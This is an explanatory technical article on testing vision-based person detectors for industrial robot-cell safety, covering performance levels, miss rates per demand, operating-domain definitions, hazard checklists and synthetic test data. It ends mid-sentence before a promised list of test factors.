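# Testing Industrial Safety Vision Models with Synthetic and Augmented Data

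## How vision-based safety functions work and why their test data are scarce

A safety function is a machine function whose failure raises the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. Factories have long used fences, light barriers and laser scanners for this. Some developers now use cameras and a vision model, a learned model that detects and locates people in the camera images. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tried such a system in a real-world setting and found that it stopped the robot before a collision. Bayoudh (2025), of the company Arcure, describes a vision system for worksite vehicles that warns the driver and the pedestrian and can slow the vehicle.

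The main reason to use cameras is to increase output. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safeguards protect workers but restrict how people and robots can share a workspace, and that the robots often run much slower than they could.

A vision model needs testing before people rely on it. The most useful test images show a person in a situation where the model might fail, but recordings of such situations are scarce. Testers therefore alter real images, render scenes from 3D models, or generate images with AI.

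### From camera image to machine stop

Each camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames. For each frame, the vision model returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" or "vehicle" and a score for how strongly the model's output favours that label. Software drops every rectangle whose score falls below a threshold. It then merges the rest across cameras and successive frames and works out how far each person is from the machine. If anyone is too close, the software sends a request to the safety controller, which slows or stops the machine.

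The person keeps walking while the system responds. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, the person comes 0.8 metres closer during a hypothetical half-second delay between the camera exposing a frame and the arm stopping. The stop has to begin when the person is at least that far away, plus the distance the arm covers while braking. In The Robot Report, the sensor company Veo described a system that calculates this protective separation distance from the state of the robot, the positions of the people and the system's delay.

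A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when a person is present and the vision model does not report them. The system then sends no stop request, and the arm continues at full speed. One missed frame seldom matters, because the next follows a fraction of a second later. Safety engineers therefore use the demand as their unit of counting. A demand is one occasion on which the safety function has to act, such as one person entering the cell, and it may span dozens of frames. A miss is dangerous when it lasts, for example when a worker crouches behind a crate and the model fails to report them in frame after frame for the same reason.

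The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the system detects a person where there is none. Its main effect is lost production. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), Sensory Robotics, which sells sensing systems for robot cells, says that stopping, restarting and revalidating a robot takes up to ten minutes in some cases. The company has an interest in a high figure, but even one-minute stops add up on a busy line. False alarms can also reduce safety indirectly, because workers who lose time to needless stops have a reason to bypass the safeguard.

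Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. At the extreme, a model that reports a person in every frame misses no one but keeps the robot stopped all the time.

### The robot cell

A robot cell at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich is a convenient worked example because its developers have published their requirements, test numbers and some of their failures. Kurzidem and colleagues describe it in their white paper dated 9 April 2026.

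A robot arm stands in the middle of a production hall. Trained workers move about freely and may carry things such as toolboxes. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), driverless carts that transport goods, share the floor with them. The arm must stop for people but keep working when an AGV comes near. Kurzidem and colleagues do not count a collision between an AGV and the arm as a safety hazard, and assume that the AGVs have their own conventional means of stopping for people.

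Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth from different angles. If a box hides a worker from one camera, the other two may still show them. The extra views help less when a worker's appearance makes them hard to detect. For example, an unfamiliar protective suit can cause the same difficulty from every angle.

The cell is part of a wider Fraunhofer IKS project, *PROTECT*, whose developers divide the floor into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the first zone, slows when a person is in the second and stops when a person is in the third. It doesn't change speed for AGVs. A learned model is attractive because the system has to tell people from AGVs. If the arm could stop for anything that came near, a laser scanner would be enough.

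The developers also added a conventional motion detector as a fallback, which flags anything that moves, regardless of its appearance. It covers a walking worker in a strange suit but does little for one standing still, and motion alone does not distinguish a person from a vehicle. For now, the camera system assists light barriers rather than replacing them, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net*.

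### Test objects and learned models

A light barrier sends beams across an opening and stops the machine when something interrupts one. To test it, a technician passes an opaque rod of a specified diameter through the field, typically 14 millimetres if the device must detect a finger and 30 if it must detect a hand. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Its test object is a dark cylinder about as thick as a shin.

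The physics behind these tests is simple, so a tester can try the object that is hardest to detect and infer the results for others. If a 14-millimetre rod interrupts a beam at every position in the field, so will any opaque object at least as thick, whatever its colour or shape. The dark cylinder was chosen as a hard case for the scanner because most other surfaces reflect more light, though mirrors are an exception.

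Nobody can make such a rod for "a person". Kurzidem and colleagues describe the paradox that machine learning is most useful where no exact specification exists, and give the definition of a human as an example. Instead of a specification, the developer has thousands of training pictures in which somebody has marked the people. How the model will behave on a picture unlike those is uncertain. Correctly detecting a thousand workers in overalls is little evidence that it will detect the next worker in a fire protection suit. On a test set that included many hard cases, the cell's detector missed about a quarter of the people.

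A camera-based safety system may or may not use a learned model for detection. A depth camera measures the distance to the surfaces in view, and software can guard a zone using those distances alone. *Robots Meet Humans*, by Buerkle and Oboril, describes algorithms from Intel Labs that separate the floor from the objects on it and static objects from moving ones. Neither task requires a description of what a person looks like.

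Sensory Robotics brought its SR-1 system to market in June 2026. SR-1 is certified under UL 1740, a North American safety standard for robots. It also reached Performance Level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for machine controls, with a calculated probability of dangerous failure of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The company's public statements do not support calling it the first certified learned model in a robot cell. The launch announcement, Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), describes time-of-flight sensing, which measures distance by timing reflected light, and a robot that stops if "someone or something" gets too close, which geometry could achieve without a learned model.

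In the fineeng.eu interview *COMPETITIVE ADVANTAGE*, chief operating officer Mark Gagas mentions "true 3D human detection" and an option to ignore known vehicles. To tell vehicles from people, that option might use a learned model or position data from the vehicles. Neither text mentions machine learning. It is therefore unclear whether SR-1 uses a learned model, so it cannot serve as a precedent for certifying one.

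### Why real test images run short

Most of what the cell's own cameras record is of little use for testing, because it shows an empty hall or people walking upright in ordinary work clothes. Kurzidem and colleagues had trouble with rarer cases, including a person bending down to tie a shoe, a person hidden behind the box they were carrying, and people in clothing that covered them fully.

Suppose a worker in a fire protection suit enters the cell once a month. A year of continuous recording then contains twelve visits. Each may contribute hundreds of frames, but these show the same person in the same light, so they provide far less evidence than hundreds of independent images would. Combinations of unusual clothing and posture are rarer still. If the suited worker crouches on one visit in twenty, the tester waits on average twenty months for a single example. Public image collections do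 not make up for this shortage, because most of them show people standing or walking upright, as Kurzidem and colleagues note.

Missed detections are also hard to find in the records of a running plant. A false alarm stops the arm and somebody has to restart it, so people notice. When the system misses a person, the arm keeps moving, and nobody learns of the error unless the arm hits the person or someone reviews the footage.

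Staging the scenes helps up to a point. Kurzidem and colleagues collected their images in a laboratory copy of the cell, where a staff member acted out the shoe-tying. But the situations of greatest interest put a person within reach of a moving arm when the safety function may fail, and no responsible tester would stage that. Parking the arm makes the scene safe but also changes it, because the arm no longer casts moving shadows or passes between the camera and the person.

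Privacy concerns limit the footage a plant can keep. Cameras that run all day film identifiable employees. In the European Union such footage is personal data, and in Germany a works council has a say in the use of equipment that can monitor staff. A company may therefore delete recordings early or blur faces. Blurring is awkward for testing because it changes the appearance of the people the model has to detect.

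Annotators then have to label the images by drawing a box around every person, including those who are half hidden. Without a label recording that a person was there, a missed detection can't be counted. The Fraunhofer team did the labeling in-house for a test set of 2,520 frames, marking 7,532 people, or about three per frame. The hardest images take the most care, because a tired annotator can easily overlook the same person behind a crate that the model overlooks.

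### Synthetic images in training and in testing

Testers can make the missing images in three ways. Augmentation alters a real image, for example by blurring it, darkening it or adding an object. Rendering computes an image from a 3D model of the scene, in which the tester chooses where the people, lamps and cameras go. Generation uses a generative AI model to produce an image from a text description, a sketch or another picture. Synthetic test data are test images made by rendering or generation. The methods overlap slightly, because a generative model can also augment a real photograph, for example by adding a person.

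Developers mostly use these techniques for training. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review detectors that have to keep working when conditions differ from those in the training images. They call synthetic data an "enabler" when it improves the detector through training and a "probe" when it exposes the detector's weaknesses through testing. They judge its use for testing and validation to be "considerably less explored" than its use for training. The researchers work at Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes and draw many of their examples from military vehicles, but their judgement covers object detection in general.

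A tester cannot assume that synthetic images that work for training will also work for testing, because a poor image causes different problems in each. Bayoudh's company applies filters that imitate weather, dust and scratches to its training images. If the dust looks slightly wrong, the training may still help, and a trial on real images will show whether it did. Hofmeijer and colleagues report several studies in which making synthetic training images more varied improved detectors' performance on real images more than making them more realistic did.

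Test images get no such trial unless the tester arranges one. If the model misses a rendered worker whose outline no real camera would produce, or detects one that stands out more cleanly than a real worker would, the result may not hold on the factory floor. Using the same tool to make both training and test images adds another risk, because a model trained on a particular dust filter may do well on test images from that filter and badly in real dust.

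In return, synthetic images give the tester control over the scene. Two recordings of the hall on different days differ in many ways, so a change in the miss rate could have many causes. In a rendered scene, the tester can dim the lamps, leave the worker, pose and background unchanged, and then attribute any change in the miss rate to the light. The tester can also place the suited worker behind the crate without waiting twenty months.

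Van Breugel and colleagues, cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, used generative models to make test samples for groups that the real test data represented poorly. They obtained better performance estimates for those groups than the few real samples allowed. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that conclusions from a simulated test hold only as far as the simulation is faithful and representative. Few studies so far have created rare or dangerous scenes to find failures in object detectors, and the example Hofmeijer and colleagues give of diagnosing failures by editing images with a generative model comes from biomedical imaging.

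## Turning the safety requirement into a pass criterion

A tester has to decide how many missed detections are too many. Designers first derive a permitted rate of dangerous failures from the injury the machine could cause. The tester then converts that rate into something they can count in a test.

### From hazard to performance level

Machine designers assess risk under the standard ISO 12100. In the robot cell, the main hazard is that the arm strikes a person. Kurzidem and colleagues turned this hazard into a requirement for the whole system: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel". To put a number on "improbable", they used ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls. It defines five performance levels, PL a to PL e, each with a range of dangerous failures per hour.

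The designer chooses a level by rating the severity of the injury (S1 for slight, S2 for serious and usually permanent), the exposure to the hazard (F1 for seldom, F2 for frequent) and the chance of avoiding it (P1 for possible, P2 for scarcely possible). Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) apply these ratings to a paper-cutting machine in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*. The blade can sever a limb (S2), the operator reaches under it more than once every 15 minutes (F2), and it falls too fast to dodge (P2). The result is PL e, the strictest level.

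Suppose six people an hour enter the robot cell, which counts as frequent, and an arm at full speed can injure someone permanently. The safety function then needs PL d if people can usually get out of the way and PL e if they cannot. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* that collaborative robots commonly aim for PL d.

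Kurzidem and colleagues set only PL b for their vision model, after dividing the system requirement among several components, including structural safeguards. Their white paper gives no ratings for severity, exposure and avoidance. The model's level matters because the cameras, the safety controller and the arm's drive form a chain. Hauke and colleagues explain that the links' failure rates add up and that the chain cannot reach a higher level than its weakest link. If a PL b model were the only means of detecting people, the whole safety function could reach PL b at most.

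The hourly ranges below come from Hauke and colleagues. The other columns convert the upper limit of each range, assuming continuous operation and six entries an hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit | Upper limit per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
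| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Kurzidem and colleagues required the vision model to have a "sufficiently low" rate of missed detections within the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They defined "sufficiently low" as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of PL b.

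### Hours, demands and frames

A vision model has no natural failure rate per hour. It processes frames, and its misses matter only when somebody is there to miss. The link between the two is the demand rate, which designers have to specify for every safety function, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the standard by Germany's statutory accident insurers. If *d* is the number of demands per hour and *q* is the probability that the function fails on a demand, then

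dangerous failures per hour = *d* × *q*.

With six entries an hour and a limit of 10⁻⁵, *q* must stay below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, or one missed entry in 600,000. If sixty people an hour entered the same cell, *q* would have to be ten times lower.

This calculation treats every missed entry as dangerous, although the arm may be elsewhere when the person walks in. Thumm and colleagues account for this with a third factor. Their system predicts the space a person could occupy while the robot brakes and checks this prediction every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. They multiplied the number of checks per hour by the probability that a prediction fails, which they put at 1.3 percent, and by the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact. They estimated the last factor by replaying failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, and found four contacts in 265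 billion placements. The product was at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside PL d.

Random placement assumes that failures are no more likely close to the robot than far from it. That may be wrong in the Fraunhofer cell, where the arm can hide a worker who bends down beside it. Without evidence on this point, it is safer to count every missed entry as a dangerous failure.

Getting from a demand to a frame takes a rule for combining frames. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a case from aviation, in which a camera on a taxiing aircraft has to recognise "No Entry" signs and warn the crew. The system may miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It has time for 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. If the model missed each image independently with probability *m*, the probability of seven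 or more misses would be

P = Σ (from *k* = 7 to 12) C(12, *k*) *m*ᵏ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result just meets the target at *m* = 0.124. Pai set the limit at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A model that misses one image in ten could therefore satisfy a requirement that looks far stricter.

Pai adds that successive images from one camera are not independent, so engineers may use this formula to set a requirement but not to verify that a model meets it. A model that misses every image of one sign in ten and no image of the others also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, yet it fails in one taxi operation in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. The tester therefore has to check the requirement per taxi operation directly.

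### The nine-frame argument

On the Fraunhofer test set of 2,520 frames, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 marked people, a miss rate of about 0.25. The set was close to a stress test set, one filled with hard or rare cases in order to find failures, so the figure does not show how often the model would miss people on an ordinary day. It also describes the model's raw output. The system could still combine frames and report nobody only if the model missed the person in *n* frames in a row. Kurzidem and colleagues looked for the smallest *n* that satisfies

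0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵.

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. The paper concludes that nine consecutive frames meet the requirement, provided the frames are statistically independent, which it equates with having no systematic errors.

The left side of the inequality is the probability of missing a person in one run of nine frames, but the right side is a number of failures per hour. If each of six hourly entries depends on one such run, the expected rate is 6 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds the limit. A tenth frame reduces it to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the frames really were independent, correcting the units would require only one more frame.

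The independence condition is a much bigger problem. Whatever caused the miss in the first frame is usually still there in the ninth. Let *s* be the share of entries in which the model misses the person in every frame, and let *m* be the miss rate per frame in all other entries. Even if the frames in those other entries are independent, the miss rate per entry is

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ.

Adding frames shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. If one entry in a hundred involves a person the model misses in every frame, *q* is at least 0.01 however many frames the system combines, about 6,000 times the target of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. At six entries an hour, the system would miss someone about every 17 hours, but the target allows one miss in 11 years.

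The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption. The white paper does not report how the 1,897 misses were spread over people and visits, which determines whether combining frames helps. If the misses are scattered, nearly every person is detected within a few frames, but if they all belong to a quarter of the people, those people stay undetected. The shoe-tying and box-carrying cases are systematic errors, so the independence condition does not hold in the cell. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore looked for other remedies.

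Combining frames also has drawbacks. At a hypothetical ten frames per second, waiting for nine frames adds 0.9 seconds to the system's delay and about 1.4 metres to the protective separation distance. If one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the arm, a single false detection will also stop it. Pai's rule of six detections in 12 images makes such false stops less likely, but at a miss rate of 0.25 it would fail on 1.4 percent of demands even if the images were independent.

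A second detector that works differently can catch people whom the model misses in every frame. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied driverless freight trains and concluded that a single learned channel could not reach the failure rate they needed. They recommend two channels, one using conventional image processing, with the track treated as blocked if either reports an obstacle. They also recommend a statistical test to show that the channels fail independently. The robot cell's motion detector is a second channel, but it may well fail together with the model when a worker crouches over a shoe, because the worker is then hard for the model to recognise and likely to keep still.

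### A figure devised for hardware

A failure rate per hour suits parts that wear out, such as relay contacts that weld shut or valves that stick. These parts fail at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate the rate from many identical parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the other factors in a performance level: the redundancy of the design, the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures the system detects, and its resistance to failures with a common cause.

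Hauke and colleagues distinguish random failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design or use. Only a change to the product or its use can remove a systematic failure. In their view, engineers cannot estimate the probability of such failures. For conventional software, engineers rely instead on a disciplined development process, reviews and tests. A missed detection looks systematic by this definition, because a trained model always gives the same output for the same image, and a second copy would miss the same worker.

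Pai nevertheless defends using a probability. The model is deterministic, but the situations it meets vary, so its failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs on which it errs:

P(failure) = Σ (over all inputs *x*) [1 if the model errs on *x*, otherwise 0] × P(*x*).

This definition is sound, but the rate depends on the site as well as the model. If the plant issues new protective suits, P(*x*) changes and the failure rate may jump, even though the model is the same. An hourly failure rate for a vision model therefore holds only for a stated set of conditions, and only while those conditions occur about as often as they did in the test.

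The hourly target is still worth keeping because it shows how rare dangerous misses have to be, but systematic errors need separate requirements. Thumm and colleagues call their own hourly bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, partly because their system has a single channel without redundant hardware. Other safeguards can cover a particular weakness. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a camera system that reports with high confidence that nobody is present when the lights are off. A simple brightness sensor would expose that error.

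No established standard yet specifies how to combine these requirements. According to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI software. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety, is in preparation. The comment period for a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

### Why average precision hides dangerous errors

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of reported people who are really there, and recall is the share of people present that the model detects. Lowering the detection threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it across object types, here people and AGVs. Kurzidem and colleagues consider mAP unsuitable for safety because it obscures dangerous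 errors, and they recommend counting misses and false alarms directly.

mAP is a poor pass criterion partly because it averages over confidence thresholds and over classes. The cell runs at one threshold, but average precision also reflects thresholds it will never use. A model that scores 0.98 on AGVs and 0.82 on people has the same mAP as one that scores 0.90 on both, although only people can be injured.

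Average precision also does not measure how misses cluster. For example, two models might be tested on 100 entries of 50 frames each. Model A misses one frame in each of 50 entries, while model B misses all 50 frames of a single entry. Both have 99 percent recall and, if their scores and false alarms are otherwise alike, the same average precision. Yet the system stops the arm for everyone with model A and fails to stop it for one person in a hundred with model B.

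A miss rate per frame has the same defect, so the main measure should be missed entries. The tester therefore has to record or render sequences of frames, because unrelated single images can reveal situations the model handles badly but can't show whether the system would have stopped in time. False stops also need a limit, because a model that always reports a person would otherwise pass.

### A sample pass criterion

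The criterion below is for a camera system that works alongside light barriers. It uses a representative test set, in which conditions appear as often as they do in operation, and a separate stress test set. The numbers are illustrative. If the system detects 3,000 independent entries without a miss, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.001 per entry. That bound is still 600 times the PL b limit, and showing that the system meets the limit in the same way would take about 1.8 million entries. A pass therefore does not justify removing the light barriers.

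A test case is one entry by one person, recorded as a continuous sequence by all three cameras. The system misses the entry if it has not requested a stop by the time the person reaches the protective separation distance. The entries cover the cell's written ODD, which includes lighting from 200 to 1,000 lux, walking speeds up to 1.6 metres per second, up to three people and two AGVs, carried boxes, and all work clothing used on site, including fire protection suits. The model, the threshold and the rule for combining frames stay fixed throughout. The system passes if it misses none of 3,000 independent entries in the representative test set, causes no more than one false stop per eight hours of recording in that set, and misses no entry in the stress test set. After any miss, the developer corrects the cause or the operator excludes the situation from the cell, and the tester repeats the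 test with new images.

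## Listing the operating conditions and choosing which combinations to test

The sample pass criterion applies only within the cell's written ODD, so someone has to write the ODD before anyone makes test images. Even a short list of factory conditions yields more combinations than anyone can test. The tester needs ways to find conditions missing from the list and a rule for choosing which combinations to test.

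### Writing an ODD for a factory

Kurzidem and colleagues modelled their ODD on PAS 1883, a specification for automated driving, and sorted its entries into three groups. Environment covers conditions in the hall such as airborne particles, illumination and temperature. Dynamic elements are people, vehicles and whatever people carry. Scenery is the fixed layout, including the background and the places where structures hide people or cast shadows.

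Every entry has the same fields. The one for walking speed reads, in substance:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits hold for all staff whom the safety function covers |

The tester uses the limits to choose which sequences to record or render, and the assumption to see where the entry could be wrong. Someone running at 3,000 mm/s is outside this ODD. Trained workers may rarely run, but if one does, the protective separation distance is too short.

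The driving standard ISO 34503, cited in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is everything the system may meet in reality. The designer has to make sure the system runs only inside the ODD and switches off elsewhere, so each limit needs something to enforce it. A light sensor can enforce a range of 200 to 1,000 lux. A rule that nobody enters in a fire protection suit is much harder to enforce, so it is safer to include the suit in the ODD and test the system with it.

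The document should also list assumptions about other equipment. Kurzidem and colleagues leave out mechanical loads and assume that separate measures deal with vibration. If a press shakes the ceiling where the cameras are mounted, they may produce blurred images that were not in the test set. If the assumption is written down, an engineer can check it during installation.

### Three failure types from the robot cell

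Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the safety-critical situations they found into three types:

- **Occlusion:** something hides part or all of the person from a camera, such as the box they are carrying.
- **Unusual poses:** the person is crouching, bending or lying on the floor.
- **Unexpected appearance:** clothing such as a fire protection suit or a uniform changes how the person looks.

They rely on the extra camera views to handle occlusion and on the motion detector to handle unusual poses. They suggest more varied training images to handle unexpected appearance.

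The tester turns the three types into ODD entries for posture, clothing, carried objects and the share of the body that is hidden. Kurzidem and colleagues expect the ODD to grow as developers find that a model is sensitive to conditions they had considered irrelevant or had not thought of. The developers then add these conditions to the ODD and collect images of them.

All three types concern the person or something in front of the person, rather than the lamps, the air, the lens or the camera's electronics. This may be because the images came from a laboratory, which is likely to have clean lenses and steady light. Failures observed in a recording can only involve conditions present during filming, so the tester also needs a method that does not start from observed failures.

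### Finding omissions with guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), chemical engineers take each parameter of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, combine it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each deviation would cause. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to computer vision.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger followed the light through five stages: the light sources, the medium it crosses, the objects it strikes, the camera and the algorithm. For the analysis, they added a stage for interactions between objects and split the camera into optics and electronics, which made seven. Combining the 52 parameters of these stages with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations to consider. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, so the resulting public checklist has 947 entries. They report that the work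 took nine experts a year.

The first three columns below come from the checklist and its guide words, and the last applies them to the robot cell.

| Stage and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible case in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed | Low sun through a loading door bleaches out a worker |
| Light source | Temporal periodic | The light flickers at 50 Hz | Brightness changes from frame to frame |
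| Object, texture | No | The object looks uniform | A plain hooded overall shows no face or folds |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflection passes for a real scene | A polished cabinet shows a second worker |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Dark areas lose detail | A worker in black merges with the arm's shadow |

Zendel and colleagues then checked existing datasets for stereo vision, which calculates distances from two cameras side by side. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to that task, ruled out 552 and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. Of the 289 relevant hazards, they found 34 in the indoor dataset Middlebury 2006, 57 in its 2014 successor and 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Most of the hazards they found involved overexposure, underexposure, occlusion or surfaces with little texture. Many effects of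 multiple light sources, the air and the sensor appeared in none of the three datasets.

The experts also outlined the hazards in the images and ran six stereo algorithms on them. The error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for whole images, depending on the algorithm and dataset. The checklist therefore identifies difficult places, at least for stereo matching. None of the six algorithms was a learned person detector, so a tester should treat each checklist entry as a possible difficulty until they have tested the cell's own model on it.

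The original entries were so general that two analysts could read the same one differently. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017). They dropped irrelevant entries, defined what an image must show to count as an example of each remaining one, and merged duplicates, which left 117 hazards. They also required the affected area to be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image. Across five groups of datasets, they found examples of 48 hazards and none of 50. The other 19 were doubtful, for example because the experts disagreed or the affected area was too small.

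Several of the missing cases could easily occur in a factory: a neon tube that leaves a long overexposed streak, dirt on the lenses, a cloud of particles that obscures the scene, one camera out of focus. The 2017 paper separates border cases, in which the algorithm should still give a meaningful result, from negative cases, in which it will fail but should fail in a defined way. For example, if oil covers a camera in the robot cell, the algorithm can't be expected to detect people, so the test should check that the system reports a fault and the arm stops.

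A test set built from such a checklist can also show which hazards a model handles badly. *WildDash*, a later dataset of driving scenes, records the hazards in each test case and scores a model's robustness to each hazard separately.

### Libraries of triggering conditions

The automotive industry starts from the error. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation that its design cannot handle. For example, if a model misses a worker because of their fire protection suit, the suit is a "triggering condition" for the error.

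Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, define the term for a vision model. A group of images *x* contains a triggering condition if

P(error | *x*, model) > *δ*,

where *δ* is a threshold the developer sets. The definition refers to a particular model, so the suit may trigger errors in one detector and not in its successor. Changing the model means testing the known conditions again.

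Kurzidem and colleagues recommend keeping a "library of potential triggering conditions" before and during development. An entry for the cell might state that when a worker ties a shoe beside the arm, the model misses them in every camera view and the motion detector does not trigger because they hardly move. Developers of other cells can use the entry too. This matters because missed detections leave few traces in a running plant, so a single site would build up its library slowly.

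Moustafa and colleagues treat the ODD as a product of dimensions such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian. Each point *o* in it is one combination of conditions. The model is acceptable at that point if

P(*s* ≥ *τ* | *o*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *s* is the model's performance, *τ* the required performance and *α* the tolerated chance of being wrong. A model can fail this test for two reasons. If the tester has three images of a crouching worker in a suit and the model detects the worker in all of them, the evidence is too thin, which Moustafa and colleagues call a data gap. If the model misses the worker in 40 of 100 images, it has a confirmed performance gap. More test images can close a data gap. A performance gap calls for a better model, another safeguard or a narrower ODD.

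They note that the system may need supervision and a fallback for triggering conditions outside the ODD. In the cell, that could mean a sensor that detects smoke or steam and stops the arm.

### Turning ODD entries into requirements on images

An operational design domain (ODD) gives speeds, distances and light levels, which a tester has to translate into properties that can be checked in images. Cappi and colleagues did this for LARD, an open dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. LARD combines synthetic images, initially from Google Earth Studio, with frames from real landing videos.

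The operational design domain (ODD) begins with six ranges. The first three place the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline. The other three limit how far it may pitch, roll and turn. These ranges and the camera's properties determine where the runway can appear in the image and how large it can be.

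The same calculation works for the robot cell. An object of width *w* at distance *z* from the camera, facing it, has a width in pixels of about

*p* = *f* × *w* / *z*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and people in the cell are between 4 and 9 metres from a camera. Shoulders 0.45 metres wide then measure between 50 and about 112 pixels. The tester can turn this into a requirement that the test set include people across that range, and a script can check it from the labels. Conditions without such a formula need a written justification. Cappi and colleagues translate weather into brightness and contrast, for example.

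They also sort image features into four groups by how each should affect the result. Primary features, such as a four-sided shape, are ones a runway must have. Secondary features, such as tyre marks, help identify a runway but may be absent. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference. Features in the fourth group, such as cars on a motorway, show that an object resembling a runway is something else. In the cell, floor colour would be tertiary, so the tester should vary it and expect the same detections. A high-visibility vest would be secondary, so the test set should include workers without one.

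Cappi and colleagues set four data quality requirements. The last column suggests a matching check for the cell.

| Requirement | Meaning | Finding for LARD | Check for the robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The image source is fit for the purpose | Comparison of synthetic with real images left for later work | Compare rendered with real images from the same cameras |
| Completeness | The dataset covers the ODD | Training positions fill the approach cone; the smaller test set also has varied positions | Count images for every level and chosen combination |
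| Representativeness | Each parameter has its full range and specified distribution | Training and test sets are similar, but few images show a large, close runway | Compare the distribution with records from the cell |
| Accuracy | Labels are correct and unambiguous | Software projects the runway's corners into synthetic images | Confirm that every person has a box, including hidden ones |

Cappi and colleagues checked representativeness by comparing the training set with the test set, which they assumed faithfully represents the ODD. This check is weaker than it looks, because two sets from the same image generator will resemble each other even if both differ from what a real camera would record. The real frames did differ in one respect, in that the runway tended to sit towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit.

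Cappi and colleagues also restricted the ODD to clear daylight during the work, because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night images. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removed the need for this restriction. Restricting the ODD is legitimate as long as the restriction also applies to the finished system. If a renderer cannot show steam, the plant has to keep steam out of the cell or the tester has to obtain images of it in another way. Removing steam from the ODD while it is still present in the hall would make the test look complete but leave workers at risk.

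### Why combinations matter

A test set can contain every listed condition and still omit the combination that causes an accident. *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the US national metrology laboratory NIST, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

Testing combinations is especially important for the robot cell because it has three cameras, and a single difficulty often leaves at least one of them with a good view. Suppose a worker crouches, holding a box, while low sun comes through the door. The crouch changes the worker's outline in every view, the box hides most of their body from one camera, and glare washes out the image from another. The third camera shows only a bent back. The model might detect the worker under any two of these conditions but miss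 them when all three occur together.

The tester divides the ODD into factors and each factor into a few levels. The following list has eight factors with four levels each.

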